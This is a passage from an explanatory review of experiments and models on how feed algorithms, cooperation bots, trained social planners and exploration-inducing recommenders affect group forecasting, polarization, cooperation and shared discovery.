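Results also varied widely between topics, which the table's averages don't show. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, neither alternative was better in every situation. With only three forecasts, one unusual topic can largely determine an average. In the rewiring experiment, too, the event mattered more than the algorithm.

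The accuracy results for the engagement-based feed also depend on just nine posts, because everyone with that feed saw the same three on each topic. If the most provocative posts about the share index happened to predict a rise, the feed would appear to improve forecasts in a month when the market rose. Different posts, or a falling market, could reverse the result.

The 51% threshold was also very low. Any two groups of 100 drawn from the same 200 people share about half their members, so the averages of such groups vary roughly as much as the average of all 200 would if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference on one topic would therefore need a probability of about 97.5%. An average over three topics needs less, but even the widest gap in the table, 83% against 17%, would probably not be significant unless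 it came from a very large effect on one or two topics.

The experiment is evidence that the choice of posts can matter, but weaker evidence that any of these rules is the right one. Each person saw three posts per topic, once, and could not reply or write anything. As in the SocialMuse experiment, a change in one person therefore could not affect what others saw. Lorenz-Spreen told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that the team had deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms, and that a better algorithm would be of little value if users left the platform.

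### Adding random people to the feed

A platform could also make feeds more varied by adding random posts, without estimating anyone's bias or political side. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes people more willing to change their minds.

The experiment ran for five rounds with 163 participants in the United States. In each round, people used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a statement about spending money on climate change, and gave a reason. They then saw three other people's ratings and reasons, could change their own rating, and chose up to three people to follow.

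In one condition, the algorithm recommended people with similar views, and participants saw the answers of those they followed. In the other, it recommended people at random, and participants saw answers from only one person they had chosen and two they had not. The conditions therefore differed in both the recommendations and how much control participants had over their feeds.

People changed their ratings 27% of the time with the randomized feed and 23% of the time with the similar one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changed ratings tended to move towards those of the people they had seen, to about the same degree with both feeds. Only about half of those who changed a rating gave other people's answers as the reason.

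The randomized feed led people to follow others whose views were further from their own, 1.5 points away on average compared with 1.2 in the other condition. Some increase was expected because the people they could choose from were also further away, at about 1.8 points on average. Participants still preferred those who agreed with them, and their choices undid a little under half of the variety that the algorithm had added.

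In publicity for the study, the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* quotes Proma as saying that users become more open to differing views. *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, a summary from ROC HCI, the laboratory behind the study, makes the same claim. The 2024 results support it only in the limited sense that people followed a slightly wider range of others.

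Making people more open to changing their minds would not necessarily make a group more accurate. Proma and colleagues asked about policies, so they had no correct answers to compare the ratings with. In Becker and colleagues' estimation experiments, groups improved because accurate people changed their guesses less than inaccurate people did. A feed that made everyone equally willing to change would remove that advantage.

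### Why consensus and accuracy are different goals

Burton and colleagues give the example of a society predicting whether the sea level will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. This question has a correct answer, so getting people to agree is useful only if they agree on that answer. A group can also disagree widely and still have an accurate average prediction, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Scott Page call "positive dissensus".

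Suppose an event is going to happen, so the correct belief is 100, and four people start at 20, 40, 80 and 100. One feed moves all four to around 50, while another changes the minds of only the two in the middle.

| | Beliefs | Mean | Variance | Average individual error | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,600 |
| Feed that builds consensus | 45, 50, 50, 55 | 50 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 2,500 |
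| Feed that persuades the middle | 20, 60, 100, 100 | 70 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 900 |

The first feed almost eliminates disagreement and slightly reduces the average individual error, but it makes the group's forecast much worse. The second feed makes the group's forecast more accurate, although members' estimates end up further apart. A platform that chose the feed with less polarization would therefore get the less accurate group forecast.

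Researchers can't score accuracy on a question such as whether religion has been good for humanity, because there is no agreed answer. On such questions, a platform may reasonably value agreement because it helps people live together. But many online arguments combine facts with values. A dispute about climate spending, for example, involves both how much damage warming will do and how much people today should pay to prevent it. Bridging may help people agree on how much to pay while hiding useful disagreement about the likely damage.

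Burton and colleagues measured consensus only on the opinion topics and accuracy only on the forecasts, so their results can't show how often a feed increases one but reduces the other on the same question. The Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that, in a field test on Facebook, Reddit and X, new ranking algorithms reduced polarization but had no detectable effect on users' knowledge of the news.

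## Can recommended connections help a group cooperate?

In the experiments described so far, sharing knowledge took people almost no effort, because the researchers passed on each estimate, idea or vote automatically. In most joint work, helping others takes time or money. A software team may know which instructions its users need but never write them, because each member would rather someone else did it. Such a group lacks cooperation rather than knowledge, so better information would not help it.

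### Why the choice of partners matters

Researchers study this problem with public-goods games, such as the common pot described earlier. In the version most relevant to recommendation, players are connected in a network and choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player 5 cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour 10 cents. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing.

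Suppose Ana has four neighbours who all cooperate. If she cooperates too, she receives 40 cents and pays 20, leaving her with 20. If she defects, she keeps all 40. Whatever her neighbours do, defecting earns her 20 cents more in that round.

Defecting can earn Ana less than cooperating if her neighbours can leave. If three of them drop her after the first round in which she defects, she gets only 10 cents a round from then on. After four rounds she has 70 cents, when cooperating would have earned her 80. If they could leave only after three rounds, she would not fall behind until the tenth. The threat of losing partners is therefore stronger when people can change partners often.

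Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that frequent changes in people's connections kept cooperation high, because people dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Nearly 800 volunteers took part in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011). However, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that selfishness still spread between people in more changeable networks, even though they were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did.

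The shape of a fixed network seems to matter less for cooperation than for estimation or search. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 people in five networks, from separate cliques to a random arrangement, and found no significant difference in contributions. Letting people move around may not be enough to sustain cooperation. When Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let players move about a grid, clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating neighbours who cheated them.

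### Bots that suggest whom to drop

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested whether bots could help people choose partners. Groups of 16 people played the game for 30 rounds. After each round, the software picked 5% of the pairs at random and let one person in each pair make or break the tie between them. In most conditions, every participant had one bot as a neighbour. Some of these bots always cooperated and offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie, which the person could turn down.

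The experiments involved 1,024 people in 64 groups, with eight groups in each condition. The table gives the average share of people who cooperated.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a tie with a randomly chosen person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

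The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% therefore comes from only 128 of the 1,024 people. It was the only sizeable increase, although these groups happened to start lowest.

Bots that didn't offer changes to connections made little difference. Cooperation still declined, whether the bots always cooperated or copied their neighbour's previous choice. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that such bots raised cooperation in some experiments but not in others.

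Introducing people to cooperators was the worst of the three kinds of offer. It connected defectors to cooperators, who lose 5 cents on every such tie, and it never removed a tie. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely to when more of those neighbours cooperated. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) links the effect of group size to social loafing, people's tendency to contribute less when they feel that their share will hardly be noticed.

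When bots offered tie changes at random, cooperation held steady. That closed well over half of the final gap in cooperation between groups without bots and groups whose bots targeted defectors. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra chances to change partners. The bots' offers raised the share of pairs that could change a tie each round from 5% to 16%. A platform might get much of the effect by making it easier to leave a bad partner, without modeling who is cooperative.

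The researchers also ran eight groups with a single bot that had five ties. It cut ties with neighbours who had defected and formed ties with people who had cooperated. If one of its cooperating neighbours was tied to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that tie. Otherwise, it suggested a tie to another cooperator. Cooperation held up significantly better than in groups without bots (p < 0.001). Eventually, more than half of the bot's suggestions were introductions. Introductions had failed when bots offered them to everyone from the start, but by this point the bot was introducing cooperators to each other.

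### A planner trained on simulated people

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network instead of writing rules by hand, as Shirado and Christakis had done for their bots. The inputs to this "social planner" were all the ties in a group of 16 and whether each player had cooperated or defected in the previous round. It recommended ties to make or break, and players accepted or rejected each recommendation before the next round.

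The researchers trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of the recommendations. Because this takes far more trial and error than experiments with people allow, the planner practised on simulated players for up to 50 million rounds. After the first round, a simulated player's choice followed this formula:

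log-odds of cooperating = β₀ + β₁ × neighbours + β₂ × cooperating neighbours + β₃ × share of neighbours cooperating + θ

The player's own disposition is θ, and the β values are the same for everyone. A second rule set the chance that a player would accept a recommendation, based on whether it was to make or break a tie and whether the other player had just cooperated. McKee and colleagues fitted both rules to the behaviour of the 560 people in their comparison groups.

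They then tested the planner on new groups, which played 15 rounds for real money.

| Recommendations | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Changes to a random 30% of possible ties | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators, then link cooperators | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Cooperation began at 69.5% on average across the four conditions and rose significantly only with the trained planner.

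The planner almost always recommended ties between two cooperators. It never recommended ties between two defectors and always recommended cutting existing ones. As the game went on, it recommended fewer new ties between defectors and cooperators and became more likely to recommend cutting the ones they had. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. The groups developed a well-connected core, 97% of whose members were cooperators. Most people at the edge were defectors, and their few neighbours were nearly all cooperators.

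This differs from the explanation based on losing partners, because defectors earned more on average than cooperators throughout the game, yet people increasingly cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part. A defector whose few neighbours all cooperate has no other defectors to copy and can see that others are paying for the benefit.

The planner also created many connections, so their number might have explained its success. The researchers tested this with two more planners. One made about as many connections as the trained planner but ignored how people had behaved, and the other made as many as it could. Cooperation fell under both, steeply under the second.

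The final cooperation rates in the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. McKee and colleagues modelled their rule for separating defectors on Shirado and Christakis's bots, but groups under that rule ended at 61.2% cooperation, compared with 79.4% in the earlier experiments. The earlier groups played twice as many rounds, and every person in them had a bot neighbour that always cooperated. The planner's advantage over separating defectors is therefore clear only within McKee and colleagues' experiment.

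### What each method needs to know

The trained planner needed a view of the whole network, as well as data from hundreds of people to build its simulated players. A bot that helps people drop defectors needs to know only its neighbour's contacts and what each of them did in the last round. The single bot needed to know about slightly more of the group, because it also had to find cooperators elsewhere.

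In practice the difference may be small. McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner's strategy using only the two players' latest choices and the round number. If a cooperator and a defector were connected, for example, the rule suggested cutting the tie 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In a test with 224 people in 14 groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had, without the complete view that had helped the researchers discover the strategy.

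A platform could therefore apply such a rule to one pair of users at a time. The rule would need something other than the round number to determine when to become stricter, since an online community has no last round. Either method also needs an accurate record of who has cooperated. The game supplies one automatically, but a platform may record who answers questions and not who checks the answers. Burton and colleagues' rewiring rules for forecasts didn't need a track record, but a comparable rule for cooperation would need one unless it relied on random changes.

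In one of Shirado and Christakis's conditions, people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. The offers to drop defectors still worked, so a platform would not need to hide what it was doing.

### How many bots, and how strong an influence

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, *PNAS*, 2026) uses mathematics and simulations to study how many bots a network should have and how strongly they should influence their neighbours. The bots occupy random places in a fixed network and respond to the people around them, but do not recommend ties. The people tend to imitate neighbours with higher earnings.

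The model gives the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run. Let b be the benefit a cooperator gives each neighbour, c the cost of giving it, and k the number of neighbours each person has. For bots that reward cooperation and withhold the reward from defectors, much as a tit-for-tat player does, the minimum is

((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1)

With the payoffs from the experiments (c/b = 0.5) and four neighbours each, the required share of bots is (2 − 1)/3, or one third of the network. Bots that give nothing to anyone can also help, because they separate cooperators from defectors, but they would have to make up two thirds of the network. Fewer bots are needed if their influence is stronger. For example, if they tripled the difference between what they gave cooperators and defectors, a sixth of the network would be enough.

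Adding more bots eventually reduces cooperation, which peaked in the study's main example when bots made up about 40% to 50% of the network. Too few bots cannot protect cooperators from exploitation, while too many break up clusters of cooperators and block connections through which defectors might learn from them.

These results may explain why tit-for-tat bots failed in Shirado and Christakis's experiment. On average, fewer than one in five of each person's neighbours were bots, but the formula requires nearly two in five for people with as many neighbours as they had. The comparison is only suggestive because people in that experiment could change their ties and may not simply have imitated high earners. Few platforms could make a third of their members bots, so suggesting ties looks far more practical than adding bots to set an example.

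The main results don't show where bots should be placed. In supplementary simulations, Fu and colleagues tried placing agents based on language models at the best-connected points, but they leave the choice of position to future work.

### Connecting people who disagree

Cooperation on a problem such as climate change also depends on whether people accept that they should contribute. *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth, 2023) simulated how willingness to cooperate spreads through a network that starts with a slight majority of defectors. Agents influenced their neighbours, and some versions of the model also changed which agents were neighbours.

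Linking agents with opposite views brought the network to full cooperation faster than leaving it alone. Linking similar agents within two steps of each other, much as a friend-of-a-friend recommender would, slowed cooperation. The new contact's distance in the network hardly mattered, so the benefit came from the difference in views.

Two assumptions in the simulation may explain why this result differs from the failure of the bots that introduced defectors to cooperators. The simulated agents do not lose money when they meet a defector, and the researchers assumed a political climate slightly favourable to cooperation. A meeting between a cooperator and a defector was therefore more likely to win over the defector than to discourage the cooperator. In a climate hostile to cooperation, the same links might well spread defection.

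Real people can also end a conversation with someone they disagree with. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested whether suggested messages would make such conversations last. In the current version of the study, 711 people in 80 sessions discussed a controversial topic in small groups for four rounds of three minutes. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

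OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted messages for some participants, who could send, edit or ignore them. One kind of assistance used only the participant's own opinion and argued for it firmly. The other also considered the opinions of the rest of the group, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground. The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of members of the same group, which is higher when people join others who agree with them.

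Help expressing one's own opinion increased the number of messages by up to 38% and made their tone slightly more positive. It did not significantly change segregation compared with no assistance (p = 0.608), and the groups' opinions moved further apart. Suggestions that took others' views into account lowered the correlation by 0.135 on average, a significant improvement over no assistance (p = 0.004). People switched groups about equally often in all these conditions, and only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion. The suggestions appear to have changed which groups people were willing to stay in or join, but not their opinions.

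Huq and colleagues' explanation is that conversations normally become less friendly as opinions in a group get further apart, and that the suggestions largely prevented this. The evidence for the role of tone is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary tone separately. In a condition added in May 2026, they showed 154 people the same advice as a written instruction. Messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not fall. These sessions took place about nine months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

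The model wrote 37% of the messages in the groups with the more considerate suggestions, and people sent nearly all of those unedited. Some of the goodwill may therefore have depended on participants mistaking the model's words for one another's. The groups also had no task to complete, so the experiment can't show whether mixing opinions made them better at working together.

### From cooperation to problem-solving

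A group can fail even when everyone wants it to succeed. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, 4,000 people took part in 230 sessions of a colouring puzzle. Each network had 20 positions, and each player chose one of three colours, with the shared goal that no two neighbours match. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and their pay depended on how quickly the whole network solved the puzzle, so nobody gained from free-riding.

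Groups still got stuck. Often every player had the best available colour given their neighbours' choices, but a clash remained somewhere, and removing it required someone to create new clashes temporarily. A group searching a rugged landscape can get stuck on a minor peak for the same reason.

The researchers replaced three people with bots that usually reduced clashes but chose a colour at random 10% of the time. With these bots in the best-connected positions, the median time to a solution fell from 232 seconds to 103. Groups solved 17 of 20 puzzles within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. Bots that never acted randomly, or did so 30% of the time, made no significant difference, and neither did bots in other positions. Since only one of the nine combinations of position and randomness clearly beat groups of people alone (p = 0.015), the result needs repeating.

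Groups with the bots did about as well as groups in which the researchers had fixed the colours of three positions in advance, using a known solution. This suggests that an algorithm can help a group find an answer that the algorithm doesn't have. But the researchers had made sure every puzzle could be solved, and any player could recognise a clash, whereas many hard problems come with no guarantee of a solution and no easy way to spot a mistake.

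Cooperation games are even easier for an algorithm's designer, who knows before the first round that the best outcome is for everyone to contribute. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a planner that decides how to share out resources, rather than who connects with whom, and tested it with people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to simulated networks. In both of these later studies, the researchers could also define a good result in advance and reward the planner for approaching it.

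McKee and colleagues suggest that their method could also help with innovation and discovery. Its most direct use would be to encourage people to share what they find, since a group can't benefit from a good solution that its discoverer keeps secret. The method could also be trained to improve the search for solutions if simulated people searched as real people do and a program could score each solution, as it can when data scientists tune a statistical model.

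However, surrounding defectors with cooperators works by making everyone behave alike. That helps in the game, where someone who behaves differently from a cooperative group costs it money. In a search, the person who differs may be like Finn in the earlier example, who has a poor solution but is on the slope that leads to the highest peak. If a planner surrounded Finn with the current best performers, he would copy them and stop climbing toward that peak.

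## What happens if an algorithm always recommends the best solution known so far?

An algorithm that always recommends the best known solution gives each person sensible advice, but it can leave the group stuck with a mediocre solution because it never recommends untested ones that might be better. People have little reason to test these themselves. Whoever does spends time or money and may be disappointed, while everyone who hears the result can use it without doing the testing. The result is therefore a public good, like the common pot in the cooperation games.

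### The cost of never trying the alternative

Suppose 100 people choose, one after another, between two options. The known option always yields 5. Nobody has tried the other, which has a 40% chance of yielding 10 for everyone who chooses it and otherwise yields nothing for anyone. A single trial would show which is true.

The first person compares 5 with 0.4 × 10 = 4 and takes the known option. Nobody learns anything new from that choice, so everyone after faces the same comparison and chooses the same way, and the group earns 500 in total.

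If the first person tries the new option and the rest learn the result, the expected total is

4 + 0.4 × (99 × 10) + 0.6 × (99 × 5) = 4 + 396 + 297 = 697

The first person gives up 1 on average, and the other 99 together gain 198. An algorithm that always recommends the option with the highest expected payoff would leave the group at 500.

When payoffs vary by chance, a group may try the second option after the first disappoints people, or it may never try it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and everyone chooses the option that looks best on the evidence so far. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) proves that the probability that nobody ever tries the less promising option is at least the initial difference between the two expected payoffs. If the expected payoffs are initially 0.6 and 0.5, for example, that probability is at least 10%, even if the second option is actually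 better in many of those cases.

### Recommending the new option without saying why

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, asked how a recommender could get people to explore without forcing or paying them. In their model, the recommender sees every past choice and payoff, while each person sees only a recommendation. People know the rule the recommender uses, and they follow its advice only if they expect to gain.

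The problem is easiest to solve when people don't know their place in line. In the case above, the recommender could announce that it will send the first person to the new option and everyone else to whichever option has proved better. Someone who is told to try the new option, and is equally likely to be anywhere in line, can then work out the chance that it has already proved better.

| Situation | Probability | Recommendation | Expected payoff of the new option |
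|---|---|---|---|
| First in line | 0.01 | New option | 4 |
| Later, and the new option pays 10 | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | New option | 10 |
| Later, and the new option pays nothing | 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 | Known option | 0 |

The new option comes recommended with probability 0.01 + 0.396 = 0.406, and following that recommendation is worth

(0.01 × 4 + 0.396 × 10) / 0.406 ≈ 9.85

This is far more than 5, so people follow it, including the one person for whom it is really worth only 4. A recommendation to take the known option is also worth following, because it means the new one has failed. Even in a group of two, the recommendation would be worth about 5.7.

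Before places in line are settled, everyone expects to do better under this arrangement, with an average of 6.97 instead of 5. Kremer and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know their place in line wants the same thing as a planner who cares about the average person.

If people do know their places in line, the first person refuses to try the untried option. The second knows this, so a recommendation can't mean that someone has tested it, and the second refuses too. Kremer and colleagues show that no recommendation policy can get people to try the untried option when the known one never pays less than the untried one's expected payoff. That condition holds here, because the known option always pays 5 and the untried one has an expected payoff of 4.

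The recommender can do more if the first option is also uncertain. In one of their examples, the first option's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and the second's anything from −5 to 5. The first person takes the first option because its average is higher. If the second person could see the result, they would try the second option only if that payoff was below 0, which has a one-in-six chance.

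Suppose the recommender instead hides the result and recommends the second option whenever the first paid 1 or less, which happens one time in three. A second person who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option paid between −1 and 1. That range averages 0, the same as the second option's average, so the person has no reason to refuse. Hiding the result doubles the chance of exploration.

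The recommender can get later people to try the second option even after the first has paid more than 1, because the recommendation may mean that someone has already tested the second and found it better. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who take a worse option stays below a fixed limit however large the group is, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

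Waze, a navigation app, faces this problem because its information about how fast a road is comes from the drivers on it. Kremer and colleagues report that Waze's co-founder admitted the app sometimes sends drivers down a route because it has no information about that route. If Waze did this too often, drivers would stop using it.

### How many untested recommendations people will accept

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, calculated how often a recommender can recommend a product before it knows that the product deserves it. They call these recommendations "spam". Users can't distinguish spam from genuine recommendations, so they follow both as long as enough of the recommendations are genuine.

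Their simplest example involves a new film and two audiences, one after the other. With the payoffs used above, the film is worth 10 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The probability that it is good is 0.4, and doing something else is worth 5. Suppose the recommender's own research detects a good film half the time and never mistakes a bad one for a good one.

The recommender then has a 0.2 chance of knowing that the film is good, in which case it recommends it to everyone. Otherwise, it recommends the film to a random half of the first audience. A viewer therefore receives a recommendation with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability that a viewer receives a recommendation and the film is good is 0.3, with 0.2 from cases where the research detected that it was good and 0.1 from cases where the research missed it. A recommended film is therefore good half the time and has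 an expected value of 5, which is just enough for viewers to follow the advice. If the recommender recommended the film to everyone whether or not it knew the film was good, its advice would carry no information. The film's expected value would remain 4, and nobody would watch it.

Spam may still not be worthwhile. When the research has found nothing, the film has only a 0.25 chance of being good, so each person who watches it loses 2.5 on average. With these numbers, spam is worthwhile only if the second audience is more than twice as large as the first.

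In the full model, people arrive continuously, and the best policy is to send very little spam just after a release, when users know that the recommender can hardly have learned anything. It can send more as time passes, because users think it more likely that someone has found the product to be good. If no good news arrives for long enough, the recommender stops recommending the product. The group learns more slowly than it would if the recommender could order people to try the product, but still explores more than it would if the recommender disclosed everything it knew.

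The recommender's own research gives users their first reason to believe a recommendation. Without some initial evidence like this, nobody would try a product that looks unappealing at first, and the recommender would never get the information it needs to make its advice credible.

Che and Hörner apply the same reasoning to recommendations of people. The professional network LinkedIn paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit over repeated emails asking people to connect with its users. Che and Hörner argue that such mass invitations destroy the credibility that later invitations depend on.

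### Objections about trust and disclosure

These schemes work only if people know little about one another's choices. In the example of the 100 people, the first person would refuse if they could see that no one had gone before them. In *Economic Recommendation Systems*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015) show that Kremer and colleagues' scheme fails even if each person sees only what the previous person chose, without the payoff. They designed a scheme that can still work in large networks where most people see few others' choices and only a small number see many. For a million people, their condition would allow about 250 to see the choices of more than about 30 others. Social platforms often show people the choices of far more than 30 others.

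Users also have to believe that the recommender explores only as often as it has promised. They can't check this from the recommendation alone, because a platform paid to promote the new option would make the same recommendation. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) sets out conditions under which a monopolist makes personalized purchase recommendations that reduce welfare. Che and Hörner argue that a platform can build a reputation by limiting how many titles it recommends, since users will ignore its advice if it recommends too many. This restrains the platform only if users notice when it exceeds that limit.

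Both models also assume that people calculate as in the table above. Slivkins notes that real users may dislike being singled out to explore, or may be reluctant to follow advice given without evidence. They might therefore not follow a recommendation even if its calculated value is 9.85.

Kremer and colleagues' scheme works when everyone knows the recommendation rule, and the recommender only has to hide whether a particular person is an explorer. A platform could therefore tell users that it occasionally recommends things it knows little about, and ask for their consent. According to Microsoft's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, a summary of a talk on an earlier version of Che and Hörner's paper, full disclosure may even be the best policy in some cases, including cases where people choose when to receive a recommendation.

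If the recommender paid the explorer, it would not need to hide anything. In the worked case, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the first person, and the group would gain 197. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a recommender with a limited budget should spend all of it on the first person it needs to persuade. Che and Hörner doubt that payment works well online, because someone paid to stream a song or review a film may not listen or watch closely.

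*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people evidence instead of unexplained recommendations. The platform decides whose experiences each person will see before it knows how those experiences turned out, so it can't select the ones that favour a particular option. It puts early users in small separate groups, and each user sees only the choices and results of earlier members of their own group. In some groups, one option happens to give bad results at first, so people switch to the other. Later users see the results from all the groups, which together contain enough trials of both options to compare them.

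This method lets the platform explain what it is doing and still get people to explore, for much the same reason that slow networks help on hard problems. More elaborate versions learn at close to the best possible rate, even compared with an algorithm that could make everyone's choices. But the method depends on chance differences between groups, so it would fail in the case of the 100 people, where the known option always gives 5 and no group would have a reason to abandon it.

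### When recommendations replace innovation

A group can explore too little even if nobody is calculating their own advantage. In Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan's *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2024), simulated agents simply copy when they can and innovate when they can't. The model concerns knowledge that builds up in steps, such as successive versions of a tool.

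Each piece of knowledge, or trait, has a level and a payoff. An agent must acquire traits in order of level, so it needs one at level 3 before it can have one at level 4. Each level has 100 possible traits, and an agent can have only one of them. About half the traits are worth nothing, most of the rest are worth little, and a few are worth around 50.

Each of the 100 agents starts with no traits and 1,000 units of effort, and has three ways to reach the next level.

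| Action | Cost in effort | Trait the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Take a recommendation | 1 | The most valuable next-level trait that anyone has discovered |
| Copy a peer | 5 | The next-level trait of the neighbour with the highest total payoff |
| Innovate | 10 | A next-level trait chosen at random, or nothing if it is worthless |

In each time step, an agent consults the algorithm with probability r and its neighbours otherwise. If it acquires a trait this way, its turn ends. If there is nothing to copy, the agent tries to innovate, which uses the 10 units of its budget whether or not it succeeds. On average, one newcomer with no traits and a full budget replaces an existing agent in each step. The simulation runs until the agents' average total payoff stabilises.

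Agents reached higher levels the more they relied on recommendations, but this did not always make them better off. Neither pure peer learning (r = 0) nor pure recommendation (r = 1) gave the highest average payoff at any network density. Payoffs were highest when agents averaged about one neighbour each and used recommendations about 70% of the time.

Under these rules, pure recommendation does badly because agents stop searching a level once anyone finds a useful trait there. Suppose the first useful trait discovered at level 4 is worth 2. The algorithm then recommends it to every agent that reaches level 3, and they all accept it, so nobody searches for the level-4 trait worth 50. The algorithm recommends the best trait discovered so far, but it usually has only one to choose from. Agents climb quickly and with little effort, but through a series of mediocre traits.

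When agents sometimes turn to their neighbours instead of the algorithm, they often find nothing to copy and have to innovate. This produces several traits at each level, and the algorithm can then spread the best of them. Agents who learn only from their neighbours also make discoveries, but a good one spreads only from neighbour to neighbour and takes five times as much effort to acquire.

The benefit that Czaplicka and colleagues attribute to combining peers with recommendations may therefore come largely from some agents having no one to copy. In a random network where agents have one neighbour on average, about 37% have none, and those agents innovate whenever they don't use the algorithm. Another simulation supports this explanation. Agents that chose a random neighbour to copy, instead of the most successful one, did worse without the algorithm but better when they used it often. Random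 neighbours seldom had a better solution to copy, so these agents innovated more.

The most important assumption is that the recommender knows the payoff of every trait anyone has discovered, and that each trait is worth the same to everyone. A real platform can only estimate payoffs, so it might rank a good solution too low because the first person to try it had bad luck. That can't happen in the model, where the algorithm's only weakness is that it discourages people from discovering new traits. The algorithm does nothing to offset this weakness, but one with the same knowledge could withhold some recommendations or send some agents to untried traits, as Kremer and colleagues' recommender does.

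The 70% figure also depends on the costs and on the rule that successful copying prevents innovation in the same turn. Czaplicka and colleagues found that an intermediate share was best for every set of costs they tried, but the exact share changed. They have not tested the model's predictions on people.

### Strategies discovered by AI

An AI system can do some of the exploring, so that no person has to risk worse results by trying something new. For the group to benefit, people must then recognise that the AI's solution is better, learn it and pass it on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 people that tested whether they would do this.

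Participants made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each move. Those who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each of the remaining seven moves earned 400, for a total of 2,650. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few to find this strategy.

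The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were AI systems that had learned the game by trial and error. These systems trained for about five minutes, making 20,000 attempts across 1,000 networks, while the people in that generation practised on six networks. All players in later generations were people. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network themselves, before playing new networks for the next generation to watch. Nobody knew which of the earlier players were AI systems.

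Of the 600 people in populations without AI, only one discovered the better strategy, and four others later learned it. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with AI players, at least one person in every later generation used it. In the other six, people learned it but it later died out. In the first generation that could learn from earlier players, people in the populations with AI scored about 405 points more than people in those without. In the last generation, they scored about 229 more. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the populations with AI described the strategy in writing, so many had understood it instead of just copying the moves.

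People passed the strategy on mainly because they could see who was doing well. About 87% chose the highest-scoring player available. In the researchers' simulations, strategies failed to spread when they were hard to learn or when scores were too noisy to show which players were better. The researchers had to adjust the game carefully because, in pilot tests, people discovered simpler strategies without help and could not learn or pass on more complicated ones.

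The AI systems could also make thousands of mistakes with almost no consequences, because the game was a simulation. They could not explore this way if each trial required someone to eat at a restaurant or take a new medicine.

The displayed scores in this experiment led most people to copy the best player they could see, much as an algorithm that recommends the best known solution would, although no algorithm made recommendations. Copying worked well because the AI players had already found the best strategy in the game. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether people who copy an AI system's strategy stop looking for a better one.

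## Can every individual gain while the group becomes less varied?

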